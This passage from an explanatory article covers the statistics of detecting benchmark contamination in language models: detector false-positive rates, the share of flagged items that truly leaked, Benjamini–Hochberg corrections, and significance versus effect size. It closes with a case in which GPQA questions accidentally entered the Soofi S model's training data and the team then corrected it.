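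A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms, but the mismatch then multiplies the error rate by a larger factor, about nine instead of five in the last row. An auditor who wants very strong evidence therefore needs a very well-matched clean set, which auditors of closed models usually lack. Questions written after the model's training cutoff are certainly clean but differ in date, and questions of the same age and source may have leaked along with the benchmark.

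Testing a model on clean items, even well-matched ones, measures how often that model gives a suspicious score to clean items in general, which is not quite the right error rate. In the coin-toss experiment that Zhang and colleagues proposed, the relevant rate is how often a model trained without a particular item x would give x a suspicious score. In their extreme example, half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on it by chance, but every model has a loss of 1 on the other unseen items. A tester who flags losses below 0.5 would see no false alarms on those other items, yet would wrongly accuse half of the developers who had removed x.

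Keeping part of a benchmark private provides matched clean items, but publishing the rest can create a difference between the two parts. Zhang and colleagues make this point about unpublished drafts of articles and books. People may discuss the published questions online, and a developer who removes those questions from the training data could still train on the discussions. This is leakage if the discussions contain close variants of the questions, but if they only explain the same topics at length, the model will do better on the published part without a leak.

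Benchmark creators can avoid these problems by adding something random before publication. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the publisher draws an identifier, such as a nine-digit number, at random from a set of N possible ones and puts it in the text. The tester later ranks all N identifiers by the model's loss. If the model has not trained on the text, the published identifier is equally likely to take any rank, so the chance that it is among the k lowest is at most

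k / N.

If the published identifier ranks first among 1,000 possible identifiers, the p-value is 0.001. The calculation doesn't require a clean model or an assumption about difficulty. But the test cannot be used on benchmarks that are already public, and it would miss a leak if someone copied the questions without the identifier.

### How many flagged items have leaked

Even a correctly calibrated detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags. If π is the share of items that leaked, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged items that really leaked is

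πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 5% of a 1,000-item benchmark leaked, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 35 of the 50 leaked items and 95 of the 950 clean ones, so only about 27% of the flagged items leaked. If half of the benchmark had leaked, that figure would be 88%. The reliability of a flag therefore depends on the share of leaked items, which the tester is trying to find out.

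Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, criticised studies of image and other classifiers for omitting false-alarm rates, even though most items in practice are not training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* recommends judging detectors by their true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and reports that most earlier methods did poorly by this standard. The next table applies some of the rates reported earlier to the same benchmark, assuming they would carry over.

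| Detector | Leaked items flagged, of 50 | Clean items flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| The same, with 1% false positives | 35 | 9.5 | 79% |
| Comparison with a twin model (OLMo 2 1B) | 1.9 | 9.5 | 17% |
| DIBA, best result at 0.1% false positives | 7.5 | 1.0 | 89% |

DIBA's flags would be fairly reliable, but it would miss 85% of the leaked items.

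A verdict on the whole benchmark can be much firmer than a verdict on any one item. In the example, a clean benchmark would produce about 100 flags, with a standard error of 9.5. The observed 130 are more than three standard errors above that, so the tester has good evidence that something leaked, even though nearly three-quarters of the individual flags are wrong. The tester can also estimate the leaked share from the share of flagged items, which is 13%:

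π = (0.13 − f) / (t − f) = 0.03 / 0.60 = 5%.

But this conclusion depends heavily on f. If the true false-positive rate is 13% instead of 10%, a benchmark with no leaks would also produce 130 flags. In the threshold table, a mismatch of half a standard deviation raises a supposed rate of 5% to 13%, so an error of three percentage points is easy to make.

### Testing many models and benchmarks

Auditors usually run more than one test. The PaCoST study, for example, ran 60. At the 5% level, 60 independent tests on clean models would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which makes even one false finding unlikely but misses many real ones.

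The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false findings instead. Let m be the number of tests and α the share of false findings that the tester will accept. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα / m,

and reports the k tests with the smallest p-values. Here is an invented example with ten tests and α = 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
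|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.09 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the tester reports the first four results, including the second, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Without a correction, five results would count as significant, and with Bonferroni only one would. In PaCoST's 60 tests, seven results passed Bonferroni and 24 were significant without a correction, so the number significant under Benjamini–Hochberg must lie between seven and 24.

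The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Tests of similar models on the same benchmark are related. A stricter version works for any kind of dependence. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.7 for 60 tests.

The same procedure can select individual items. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, score n items known to be unseen and give each suspect item the p-value

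p = (1 + number of unseen items with a score at least as suspicious) / (n + 1).

They then multiply the p-values by an estimate of the share of items that are clean, which helps them find more leaked items, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg. The estimate comes from the number of p-values close to 1, since clean items have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of leaked items cluster near 0. Benjamini–Hochberg gives a guarantee about the selected set but not about any one item in it.

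The method needs a large set of unseen items. With 1,000 suspect items and α = 5%, a single leaked item can be selected on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.00005, which requires about 20,000 unseen items. If 50 items are selected together, the limit rises to 0.0025, and 399 unseen items are enough.

In one test with Pythia-1.4B, Liu and colleagues aimed for 5% false findings and got 4.9%, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method. But the test set was WikiMIA, where all the unseen articles are recent, so unseen items taken from it for comparison would match the unseen items under test. In a real audit, the benchmark's clean questions are usually as old as its leaked ones. Liu and colleagues suggest using data from after the training cutoff as the unseen items, but that data would be newer than the clean questions. No correction for the number of tests, including Benjamini–Hochberg,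 can fix p-values that are too small because of such a mismatch.

A fair comparison of several models requires a single cleaned benchmark, but different items may have leaked to each model. Suppose a tester removes every item that a detector flags for any of ten models, with a false-positive rate of 10% for each. If the errors are independent, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the clean items will remain. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the models jointly.

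### Significance, size and presence

A small p-value does not mean that a leak had a large effect. Suppose a model scores 71% on a benchmark with 14,000 questions and 69% on an equally large matched set. The difference is only two points, but the p-value is about 0.0003. If a model scores 60% on a contest with 30 problems and 40% on a matched contest, the p-value is about 0.12. This larger gap would matter far more to someone choosing a model, but it is much weaker evidence of a real difference. Some tests do not measure scores. In the question-order test, a tiny p-value shows that the model assigns a higher probability to the published order, but its accuracy may be unchanged.

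Even finding benchmark text in the training data does not show that the text raised the model's score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* searched the training data of four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models for text from 13 benchmarks. It flagged up to about 50% of the items in COPA, which asks for the likely cause or effect of an event, and SIQA, which asks about social situations, but found no meaningful gain on either benchmark for any model. But for the largest Llama model, it estimated gains of 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

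If c is the share of flagged items, a₁ the accuracy on them and a₀ the accuracy on the clean ones, the estimated gain (the whole benchmark's score minus the clean part's) equals

c(a₁ − a₀).

With half of the items flagged, a gain of 18 points would mean the model scored 36 points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones.

The findings for COPA and SIQA are weaker evidence than they may seem that leaks are harmless. The search could flag an item for sharing eight consecutive tokens with the training data, and many such matches may be ordinary phrases. The study treats flagged items that bring no gain as false positives.

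The large gains are uncertain for other reasons. Questions whose wording is common on the web may also be easier, which would raise a₁ even if a leak gave the model no benefit. For each model and benchmark, the researchers also chose the threshold that made the gain most statistically significant, which favours high estimates. They acknowledge that their analysis shows only correlation, and that retraining without the matching text would be a better but expensive test.

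The effect of a match also depended on the model. For GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP, the most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of the items, but the Pythia models showed no significant gain, while Llama models gained on all three. The researchers suggest that the Pythia models may have been too weak to use what they had seen, although the two families also had different training data.

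### A leak confirmed in the training data

One confirmed leak, from July 2026, involved Soofi S, a model for German and English with about 30 billion parameters. The German research consortium that built it published most of its training data, including QA-base, a collection of rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Soon after the release, people examining QA-base noticed that it also contained rephrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, in English and in German translation. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, confirmed this by checking how they had built the dataset.

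The team also found the cause. Benchmarks often have separate training and test parts, and the software for QA-base selected parts labelled "train". GPQA has no training part, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels its test questions "train" by default. A wider check showed that the same kind of mistake had let in TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, three benchmarks on which the team had not reported scores.

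This evidence consists of identifiable questions in the training data and a known mistake that explains how they got there. Unlike the result of a statistical comparison, it could not be explained by differences in difficulty, date or style, and it does not depend on an estimate of how a clean model would have behaved.

The model's scores had not revealed the contamination. During the last major phase of training, which included QA-base, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. It also gained 9.0 points on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU and 18.3 on HumanEval during this phase, so a gain of 11.1 points on GPQA looked normal. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for this phase, and the GPQA questions were just part of QA-base.

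Droste and colleagues describe "slow inflation", but they did not repeat this phase of training without the GPQA questions, so it is still unknown how much of the 11.1 points came from the leak. The leak had room to raise the score, since the best models had reached about 95% by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page.

The team withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated every compared model's average score without GPQA, and released a corrected version of QA-base. Its software now accepts only those parts of a benchmark that the original publication identifies as training data. The team will also search future training data for word sequences shared with its test benchmarks. That search alone might not have caught this leak, because the questions were rephrased. Such filters missed most reworded items in the tests by Spiesberger and colleagues.
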